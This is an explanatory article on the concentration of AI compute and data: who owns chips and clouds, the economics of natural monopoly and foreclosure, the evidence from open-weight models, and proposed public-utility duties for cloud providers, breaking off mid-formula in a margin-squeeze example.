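# Governing data and compute so that no one monopolises the inputs to AI

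## What data and compute are, and who holds them

Governing data and compute means making rules about who may hold, use and withhold them. *Compute* is the processing power of specialised chips in large data centres. *Data* is the text, images, code and other records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. A developer that cannot get enough of either cannot build an advanced system. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Lawmakers, regulators and researchers have proposed many ways to keep such holdings from turning into control over the technology, including requiring cloud companies to serve their rivals, building state-funded supercomputers and creating datasets held in common.

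These proposals aim for "non-monopolistic" inputs, which can mean either that no single firm holds an input or that no single authority, public or private, decides alone who gets it. An input can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. If a ministry licensed every large chip purchase, it alone would decide who gets compute, even if a hundred firms owned the chips. A sole owner would lose most of its say over who uses an input if the law required it to serve every customer on equal terms.

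### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them. A language model's parameters start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The program compares the prediction with the token that came next, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples that people have written, on ratings of its answers, and on tasks such as coding problems where software can check the result.

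Training a model on more data takes more compute. By a common approximation, training a standard model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations. For each parameter and token, two calculations go to producing the model's guess and four to working out the corrections. Doubling the data for a model of a given size therefore doubles the compute needed, so a firm with an enormous archive but few chips can use little of its data.

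Our World in Data lists an estimated 940 septillion calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is the highest figure on its chart, although many of the newest leading models have no figure. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI models and hardware. At that peak rate, one H100 would take roughly 15,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra, and a hundred thousand would take about 55 days. In practice the training would take longer, because no real training run keeps its chips at their peak.

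Running a finished model, called *inference*, takes only about two calculations per parameter for each token, but the total is large when a model has many users. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training and half to inference. A developer therefore needs compute for as long as it has customers, not just for the few months it spends training a model.

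### Four sources of data

Web text is the oldest and largest source of training data for language models. Programs called crawlers copy public pages, and any developer with storage and bandwidth can run one, subject to copyright law and any barriers websites put up. Licensed content is material, such as news archives, books and image libraries, that the owner lets a developer use under a contract, usually for money and sometimes exclusively.

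User-interaction data is the record of what people type into a service and which answers they accept, rewrite or abandon. Only the company that runs the service collects it. A firm with a billion users gathers a great deal every day, and a newcomer cannot get it by crawling the web.

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. Producing it takes a good model and the chips to run it, so compute can partly substitute for collected data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes heavy investment in generating training data with less human involvement. It also describes an industry, worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023, that pays people to label data and grade models' answers, with much of the work going to poorer countries where wages are lower.

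### What an owner can withhold

A chip has a finite throughput, so capacity that one developer is using is unavailable to others. Whoever possesses the chip can shut everyone else out, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips are also easy to count and hard to hide in bulk. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling.

Unlike compute, data can be shared without being used up. A thousand developers can train on the same encyclopedia at once, and anyone can copy a public file at almost no cost. Data becomes scarce when its holder keeps it on its own servers, or relies on copyright and contracts to stop others from using copies. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties they consider useful for governance: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate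 data "medium" on excludability and quantifiability and "low" on the other two.

Governments can regulate AI through chips partly because a state can count chips and cut off access to them. The same properties make compute easier to monopolise, because a company can also hoard chips and deny them to others. If a regulator orders an owner to give a rival an hour of chip time, somebody else loses that hour. Sharing a dataset is different because a copy leaves the original intact, although the holder loses its exclusivity and the people in the records may lose some privacy.

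### From the lithography machine to the model

The supply chain for compute begins in the Netherlands with ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whichever company designed them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins the parts into one package.

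Nvidia leads chip design. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon and AMD also design chips that TSMC builds. Huawei, which American export controls have restricted from using TSMC, supplied roughly 6% of chips in 2025 through a separate supply chain. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at more than 90%, but they counted only data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which exclude the custom chips of Google and Amazon.

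A new chip designer needs scarce parts as well as a good design, and the incumbents have taken most of those parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and that they still take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. They use only about 11% of leading-edge processor wafers, for which they compete with makers of phones and PCs. The tightest constraint shifted from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. The memory shortage may last through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

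Cloud companies buy the finished chips and rent them out. Amazon leads, followed by Microsoft and Google. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, as Parekh (2026) reports in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*. That revenue includes ordinary web hosting and storage, but Epoch AI considers the same three companies "almost certainly" the largest AI clouds too. Smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, compete with them. The last group is the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

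If monopoly means a single firm holding the input, the chain comes closest to it at the top, where one firm makes EUV machines and one dominates chip fabrication. There are more firms further down. Google spans the most layers below fabrication, since it designs chips, rents them out and trains frontier models on them. Economists call this vertical integration.

### Who owns the chips

Different chips do different amounts of work, so Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents*. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

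In these units, Epoch AI finds that five *hyperscalers*, the largest owners of data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the compute it tracks in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total and mostly from its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

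Owners seldom disclose their chip purchases, so Epoch AI infers these figures. It first estimates how many chips each designer sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices. It assigns Google's and Amazon's custom chips to those two companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because thousands of firms buy them. Nvidia has said in several quarters that large cloud providers or hyperscalers make up about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated individual buyers' shares. Epoch AI checks those estimates against each company's capital spending and adjusts them until they fit Nvidia's totals. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. It then draws many random samples from the plausible range of each number and reports the median.

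These ownership estimates have several weaknesses. Oracle's estimated shares before 2025 are based on very little evidence. The H100-equivalent compares chips by their rated performance and ignores memory and software. The dataset includes some chips that had been sold but were not yet running, and it leaves out smaller chipmakers. "Ownership" is also used loosely, because outside investors hold stakes in some of the data centres. Epoch AI's newsletter gave rougher figures for the same trend, "about two-thirds" against roughly 60% at the start of 2024. It seems safe to say that five firms own around 70% of the compute and that their share did not fall in those two years, but the exact size of the rise is less certain.

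The 71% figure is also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, the industry sold more computing power in 2026 than in all earlier years combined, and the ownership share could have changed a lot. The signs for 2026 are mixed. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, or 56%, of the $107.6 billion in data-centre equipment that Nvidia sold in its third fiscal quarter. Neoclouds and AI developers bought the rest, which would lower the hyperscalers' share of all compute. Shipments of Google's TPUs, which could raise it, doubled in a single quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, but Google no longer keeps every TPU, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

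### Who uses them

Owning compute is different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, while Google rents out chips that its own laboratory might otherwise have used. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each frontier developer had available in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
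| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation, assuming a quarter's delay between sale and use. That gives the five developers about 38% of working compute, in line with the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that they probably used less than half. The share depends on the assumed delay, because with a delay of two quarters only about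 12 million would have been running, and the developers' share would be just over half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems for social media feeds and models for images, biology and robotics.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the two companies start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their holdings each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but the spending has kept pace so far. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Air Street Press' *State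 of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and had contracts for 26 gigawatts by July 2026. Most of the contracted capacity does not exist yet.

The use of compute may become concentrated in a few developers while ownership stays with the companies they rent from, which are often their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. The owner, SpaceXAI, trains rival models and can rent the capacity to someone else when the contract ends.

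Governments can also refuse access. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and partly loosened them later that year. Chinese developers' legal access to Nvidia's best chips therefore depended on the US government's decisions, no matter how many companies were willing to sell or rent to them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Sastry and colleagues consider compute a promising lever for public policy, but they list the centralisation of power among the risks of using it.

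## Why control of the inputs concentrates and what harm it can do

Five companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute, though no law gave them that share. Economists attribute this kind of concentration to high fixed costs, advance reservation of scarce chips, data that companies get from their users, the cost of switching suppliers, and ownership of several stages of production. They disagree about how strong these forces are in AI and whether the resulting concentration harms anyone.

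### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Training an AI model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays before the model has any customers and which stays the same however much the developer sells. After that, the developer pays only for the chip time and electricity each answer uses. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, point out that high fixed costs combined with cheap additional output have long pushed industries towards oligopoly or natural monopoly.

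An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. The simplest cost function with this property is

C(q) = F + cq

where q is output, F is the fixed cost and c is the cost of each extra unit. The average cost, F/q + c, falls as output grows. If two firms split the same output, each has to pay F, so together they spend 2F + cq. The second firm adds F to the total bill.

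Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion and running it costs $1 per million tokens. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Tokens sold per year | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Duplicated training, as a share of the two firms' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | $3 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
| 10 quadrillion | $12 billion | $14 billion | 14% |
| 100 quadrillion | $102 billion | $104 billion | 2% |

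Here it always costs less for one firm to supply the whole market than for two to share it, but the saving per token shrinks as the market grows. At 10 quadrillion tokens, a second firm adds 20 cents to the cost of each million tokens. If competition lowers the price by more than that, buyers are better off paying for two training runs.

The formula also assumes that c never rises. Suppose instead that a firm can serve 5 quadrillion tokens at $1 per million but pays $2 per million beyond that, because it has used up the cheap power and the chips it could easily get. One firm is then cheaper than two only up to 7 quadrillion tokens, where either arrangement costs $11 billion. At 10 quadrillion, one firm spends $17 billion and two spend $14 billion. For scale, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers,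 processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which is about 15 quadrillion a year.

Lithography best fits the definition of a natural monopoly, since ASML spreads an enormous development cost over a small number of machines. Leading-edge fabrication comes close. Chip design has a similar cost structure, but Google, Amazon and AMD have all been able to afford to enter. Renting out compute fits poorly, because most of the cost is chips and power, and a second data centre costs about as much as the first.

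Model training is the layer where concentration is disputed. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI in the creative industries, describes the market for generated images, songs and video as "natural-monopoly-tending" and predicts that only two or three developers of the underlying models will remain. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find economies of scale and also economies of scope, which let one firm make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. They warn that the market could tip, with a small lead growing until one firm has nearly all of it, but they also describe fierce competition among the leading developers at the time.

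The formula is difficult to apply to training partly because developers choose F themselves. Each can spend more to get a better model, and rivals then have to match it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects hyperscalers' capital spending at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Much of that buys chips to serve customers, so it isn't all fixed cost. But if F rises as fast as the market does, market growth doesn't make room for more firms.

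Marty and Warin argue that returns to scale are steep, so that ten times the data or compute can bring disproportionate improvement. This seems doubtful technically, because measured scaling laws show diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting a model's prediction error by a modest percentage. The commercial returns may still be steep if a slightly better model wins most of the customers.

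### Reserving chips in advance

Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. In such a shortage, a buyer's place in the queue matters as well as its budget. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) observes that high fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

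A company building a data centre wants a tenant that will commit to most of the capacity for years, because that commitment helps the company borrow. OpenAI can sign such contracts, but a newcomer has to promise billions before it knows whether its model will sell, or take whatever capacity is left. Marciniak describes the resulting cycle, in which compute makes better models, better models attract customers, and customers' payments finance more compute.

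Reservations are also useful because they pay for construction that might not otherwise happen. The firm that signs bears the risk. If demand is lower than expected, it will have expensive capacity to sublet, possibly to the newcomers it outbid.

### Data feedback and layered data power

People who use a product generate data, the company uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more people. Economists call this loop a data-network effect. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who have modelled it, distinguish *within-user* learning from *across-user* learning. In within-user learning, an assistant that has learned one person's habits becomes harder for that person to leave. In across-user learning, a writing tool such as Grammarly learns from millions of corrections and improves for everyone, including people who haven't yet chosen a product. A market leader is safest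 from competitors when its product learns in both ways.

Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that regulators miss much of this by asking who holds the biggest dataset in a single market. Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, divides training data into a firm's own data, licensed data, public web content and synthetic data.

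A firm can draw power from any of these categories of data along three dimensions: holding existing data, deciding who else gets access and on what terms, and running the products that generate new data. Radsch uses the term *layered data power* for what a firm gains by combining the categories and dimensions, even if it has no exclusive hold on any one dataset.

Google is the main example of how control of data concentrates. It has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, so data from one can improve the others. Its search engine also gives it control over other people's data. According to Radsch, publishers can't keep their articles out of Google's AI-written search summaries without risking their place in ordinary search results, which bring them their readers. Large companies can also offer more legal protection. Google and Microsoft promise to cover copyright claims against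 their business customers over AI output, which a small developer could hardly afford to do.

Radsch doubts that synthetic data offers newcomers a way around this problem, because the models good enough to generate it have depended on large amounts of real data.

The account is strongest on governance, where the publisher's dilemma is concrete and hard to avoid, and weaker on licensed data. Radsch concedes that exclusive deals between data owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare" and that non-exclusive licensing is unlikely to decide who wins. Reddit blocked other search engines after its deal with Google, but also sold its data to OpenAI. Radsch replies that deals can tie a data owner to one company without formal exclusivity, for example if the company pays partly in cloud credits. The paper doesn't measure how much any of these layers improves a model, so it establishes a plausible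 mechanism but not the size of its effect.

### Switching costs and vertical integration

A company that has built its data storage, security procedures and staff training around one cloud faces a large bill if it moves. Much of the cost of switching chips comes from software, because programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, need reworking before they run on another maker's hardware. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an argument by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that customers would lose money by using competitors' chips even if the chips were free. Huang has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and Google and Anthropic both run large workloads on non-Nvidia chips. Firms of that size can pay engineers to rewrite the software, but the claim may be closer to the truth for smaller firms.

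Changing models is much easier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines business use of language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models through one interface. The leading model usually kept its position for only a few months. Yet more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of those using several sent over 90% of their traffic to one. Firms may find switching difficult, or they may just pick a favourite and change it when something better appears. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch, so its figures probably overstate turnover in the wider market.

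Vertical integration can compound the other obstacles to switching suppliers. A firm that sells the cloud, the model and the office software can save its customers trouble by making the three work together, but a customer who wants to replace one may have to replace all of them. Marciniak adds that a choice of models can hide dependence on a single supplier, because several of the models may run on the same cloud or the same maker's chips.

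### When an owner gains by shutting out a rival

A company that both owns compute and develops AI can shut out a rival developer by refusing to rent to it, charging it more, offering it older chips and slower connections, or supplying everything it asked for but late. Deliberate delay is probably the hardest of these to prove, since data centres often run late for innocent reasons. The leading model changes every few months, so a three-month wait for new chips could make a developer miss its chance to lead. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, formerly the US Justice Department's head of antitrust, worries about a dominant cloud company favouring its own AI through prices, bundling or preferential access to compute.

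Foreclosing a rival developer is profitable for a cloud owner only if it earns more from the customers who switch to its own model than it loses by refusing to serve the rival. Suppose the owner earns $3 billion a year in profit from renting chips to the rival, and would earn an extra $8 billion if all the rival's customers switched. Refusing to serve the rival would then be profitable only if more than 37.5% of them switched. If a quarter switched and the rest chose other developers, the owner would give up $3 billion to gain $2 billion.

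In the example, the owner gains nothing from refusing if the rival can rent equivalent chips elsewhere, because the rival then keeps its customers. But if chips are scarce, the owner can rent the freed capacity to somebody else. If that recovers 80% of the lost profit, refusal costs only $0.6 billion, and winning a quarter of the rival's customers more than makes up for it. A shortage therefore removes much of the commercial penalty for turning a rival away, and also leaves the rival with fewer places to go.

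An older objection to this idea is that an owner with real power over an input can take a rival's profits by charging it a high price, without having to replace its business. This works less well if regulators limit the price, or if the owner fears that a successful rival will later build its own chips and data centres. The owner may then prefer offering worse terms to refusing supply, because it keeps getting paid while the rival falls behind.

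Owners of compute do serve their competitors. Google and SpaceXAI both rent chips to Anthropic. Serving a rival can therefore be profitable, though the terms may not match what the owner's own laboratory gets. Marty and Warin call data and compute "quasi-essential" facilities because a rival can operate without the best access, but its product will be worse and customers will notice.

### A model of market power in AI

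Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, ask what happens to a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. In their main model, one sector of the economy adopts AI and the other doesn't. The adopting sector has many firms, each selling its own variety of product, and new firms enter until entry is no longer profitable. AI replaces all the unskilled workers in that sector. They move to the other sector, where the extra labour pushes their wages down.

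The monopolist charges a *usage fee* for each unit produced with AI and an *access fee* that each firm pays to use AI at all, and both payments leave the country. The usage fee raises firms' costs and therefore their prices. The access fee makes it more expensive to be in business, so fewer firms survive and buyers have less variety.

The model compares welfare (real income) with and without AI by multiplying three terms:

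W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (L/(L + φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the unit costs of production before and after AI, and α is the share of spending that goes to the adopting sector. L is a domestic licence fee that every firm there pays, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily buyers substitute one variety for another. Y₀ and Y₁ are national income before and after AI.

With α = 0.5 and σ = 3, if AI halves unit costs and there is no access fee, the first term is 1.41 and the second is 1, a gain of 41% before any change in income. If the monopolist sets an access fee equal to the licence fee, the second term drops to 0.84. Firms will still adopt AI as long as it brings their unit costs down to 71% of what they would be with the old technology, and Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically raises its fees until firms are barely willing to adopt. At that point, if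 wages haven't changed, the first term is 1.19, and 1.19 × 0.84 = 1, so the fees have absorbed the whole gain from cheaper production. Only the change in income is left, and the payments abroad reduce it.

In the model, displaced workers can suffer "double harm". They lose first when cheap AI arrives and their wages fall, and again if the monopolist then raises its price a little. Firms don't go back to hiring them after the increase, because the old technology is still no better than AI, but workers pay more for what the adopting sector makes. In a standard trade model, a higher price for the technology would bring back some of their jobs. Unskilled workers may gain from a higher access fee, however, if the other sector needs skilled and unskilled labour in nearly fixed proportions. If a regulator caps one of the two fees in the model, the monopolist raises the other.

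All this is theory, with no estimate from data. It assumes a single supplier whose profits go abroad. That assumption fits a small importing country much better than the United States, where shareholders and the tax authorities would keep part of the profits. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that open models and fast followers could limit a supplier's power to charge such fees.

### The case that the barriers are low

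The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of much antitrust intervention, argued in comments to the US Justice Department that fears about AI competition "may be unwarranted". It mainly disputed the data feedback loop. ICLE found few empirical studies of the effect, and noted that the Furman Report, a review for the British government, cited just two, which contradicted each other. It also objected that if using data to improve a product counts as a barrier to entry, so does any improvement an established firm makes.

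ICLE's best example is ChatGPT. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI and years of experience in AI, yet in April 2023 ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors and Google's Bard had 19.5 million. This is good evidence that having a lot of user data doesn't guarantee success. It is weak evidence about compute, because OpenAI had access to Microsoft's data centres. The figures are also old, and Google has since become one of the leading developers.

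More recent market data supports part of ICLE's case. Demirer and colleagues counted 253 models from 43 companies on the market in January 2025, and 651 models from 85 companies in December. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point that year. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Marty and Warin cite other supporting arguments, including that smaller models trained on well-chosen data can beat larger ones.

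However, low prices today don't rule out market power later if investors are subsidising them. In *How should AI be priced?*, economists at the Toulouse School of Economics infer from providers' pricing that the providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Also, most of the new companies that Demirer and colleagues counted release open models, while the number making closed models barely changed.

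ICLE also warns that intervention can backfire. Google and Meta are among the few firms able to challenge OpenAI, so a regulator that kept large technology companies out of AI would remove some of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

### Testing the dispute against open-weight models

If control of data and compute gave the leaders a lasting advantage, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, should fall further and further behind. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

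The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. The gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading laboratories don't release all their best models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity.

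Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found on December 3 that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Followers also seem to need far less compute than leaders. According to Epoch AI's data, training Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 500 septillion calculations, while training the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released six months later, took 5.8 septillion. The two models score about the same. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, but the gap would still be wide even if that figure were far off. Marty and Warin say of DeepSeek, an earlier Chinese developer of efficient models, that such advances lower the barrier without removing it. That seems right for a company trying to lead, but too pessimistic for one content to follow a few months behind.

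The lag is strong evidence against the idea that one developer could keep advanced AI to itself for years. It is weaker evidence about control of the inputs, because somebody still has to pay for chips to run an open model, and the supply of such models depends on companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon continuing to give them away. Customers also seem to value the closed models' lead. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet accounted for less than 30% of tokens.

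*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that models will become a commodity, as railways and early utilities did, and that the value will go to those who use the models. That would hold if compute were plentiful, but if many developers with similar models must bid for the same scarce chips, much of the profit could go to the chips' owners instead.

### The evidence for each harm

The evidence that concentration raises prices is mostly theoretical. The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply, and the average price paid per token has stayed roughly constant because customers keep moving to better models. Outside the model market, the OECD paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopt older, non-generative AI. It links AI patenting to faster-rising markups (the margin of price over cost). These are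 correlations, and successful firms may patent more.

The evidence that concentrated control of the inputs slows entry is mixed. New developers keep entering the market, but few try to train the very best closed models. The OECD paper finds that industries with more concentrated AI innovation also have more concentrated sales, which is consistent with the concern but doesn't show which causes which.

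The loss of independent research is easier to see. Marciniak cites studies of a widening gap in compute between universities and companies, which leaves academics unable to reproduce or check claims about the most advanced systems. Academics who accept cloud credits may come to depend on the firms they should be evaluating. Monopoly is only part of the explanation, because a university couldn't afford a frontier training run even if many cloud providers competed to host it. Academics can still use open-weight models to study systems a few months behind the best.

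The political harms have the least evidence behind them but may be the most serious. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that concentrated ownership could make AI firms harder to tax, even domestic ones. Korinek and Vipra foresee an "unprecedented accumulation of power" if AI becomes much more capable. A related fear is that governments could misuse concentrated compute. On a smaller scale, Marciniak describes how providers already use their terms of service to decide what research to permit, what content to accept and whose accounts to close. Marciniak considers this private rule-making most dangerous when people can't do without the service, can't easily replace it, can't see how its decisions are made and have nowhere to appeal. Those conditions can be checked case by case, but nobody has yet measured how much political influence a larger share of the world's compute brings.

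## Duties on cloud providers to serve all customers on equal terms

A government that worries about concentrated compute can leave data centres with their owners and regulate how the owners treat customers. American lawmakers did this with railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers through public-utility law. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose extending those rules to AI. One of their main concerns is cloud companies that rent compute to developers and also compete with them.

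Sitaraman returned to the case for treating cloud compute as a utility in *AI as a Public Utility* (October 2026). Lawmakers never had a fixed test for what counts as a utility, and they have regulated blacksmiths, grain elevators and insurers on similar principles. The typical utility sells a service that many other businesses need, in a market where competition works badly. Cloud compute clearly meets the first condition, but the second is open to argument because several large clouds compete and renting out compute is not a natural monopoly. The case therefore rests mostly on switching costs and the shortage of chips, and it would weaken if the shortage ended.

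### Five duties and how they fail

A *duty to serve* requires a provider to accept every customer that meets its published conditions. A regulator enforces it by hearing complaints from customers the provider rejects. The duty is easy to evade if the provider can charge any price, because an offer at ten times the usual rate amounts to a refusal. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore pair the duty to serve with equal pricing.

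A *non-discrimination* duty requires a cloud provider to treat similar customers alike, including its own business units. Regulators used to make utilities file price lists, called tariffs, and charge only those prices, so an inspector could check any invoice against the list. Service quality is harder to inspect, because someone would have to find out who got the newest chips first, how fast the connections between those chips ran and how long repairs took. Customers that compete with the provider notice bad service, but they may be afraid to report a company they depend on. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that non-discrimination rules are difficult to police and may be second best to separating the cloud and AI businesses.

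Public tariffs can also push prices up. When Denmark's competition authority published the actual prices of ready-mixed concrete in the 1990s, prices rose by 15–20% within a year, according to the economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard. Suppliers could see each other's discounts, which probably made undercutting less attractive. The same could happen with compute, since there are only three big cloud providers.

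*Open access* concerns which parts of a provider's system a customer can use once the provider has accepted it. In the early days of broadband, some American campaigners wanted cable companies to let competitors such as America Online sell internet service over their wires. The equivalent for compute would be to let a developer rent bare chips, and the fast links between them, without the owner's software. Cable companies replied that good service required control of the equipment, and a cloud owner could make the same argument. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that such technical arguments are hard to separate from the owner's commercial interest. They want a regulator with technical expertise and the power to demand information.

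With *rate regulation*, the regulator sets the price itself. The usual formula for a year's permitted revenue is

R = O + D + rK

where O is operating cost, D is depreciation, K is the capital invested and not yet written off, and r is the permitted rate of return. Take an invented data centre with 250,000 chips that cost $10 billion to build and costs $1 billion a year to run, with a permitted return of 10%. If the regulator spreads the building cost over five years, first-year revenue comes to $4 billion, or $2.28 per chip-hour when the chips are busy 80% of the time. If it assumes that the chips last three years, the price is $3.04. So a guess about how fast chips become obsolete moves the price by a third. The owner knows more about its costs than the regulator does, and because it earns a return on all of K, it has a reason to overspend.

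The last duty, *interoperability*, requires a provider to make its service work with its competitors' services. Telephone regulators made companies connect calls to each other's customers and let people keep their numbers when they switched companies. Cloud providers would have to use common interfaces and data formats, which a regulator or standards body would have to test. Standards tend to lag behind new features, so customers who adopt those features can get locked in again.

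Narechania and Sitaraman would also require chip designers and manufacturers to serve all customers on equal terms, at least while chips are scarce. They cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations to companies trying to compete with it directly.

### A margin squeeze in numbers

A cloud owner can charge every outside customer the same price and still prevent a rival developer from earning a profit. Regulators call this a margin squeeze. It works because the owner's model unit pays no real rent, or pays an internal price that the parent company sets.

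Suppose a chip-hour costs the owner $1.50 to provide, and it rents chips to outsiders at $3.00 an hour. The rival's model and the owner's model each produce a million tokens per chip-hour, and each sells for $4.00 per million. Staff, training and marketing cost each developer another $1.50 per million tokens. (All the figures are invented.)

| Per million tokens | Rival | Owner's unit, paying cost | Owner's unit, paying the outside price |
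|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Compute | $3.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Other costs | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Profit | −$0.50 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |

The rival is exactly as efficient as the owner's unit, and it loses money on every sale. An *imputation test* detects this by redoing the unit's accounts as if it paid what outsiders pay, as in the last column. The owner passes if

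p ≥ w + d

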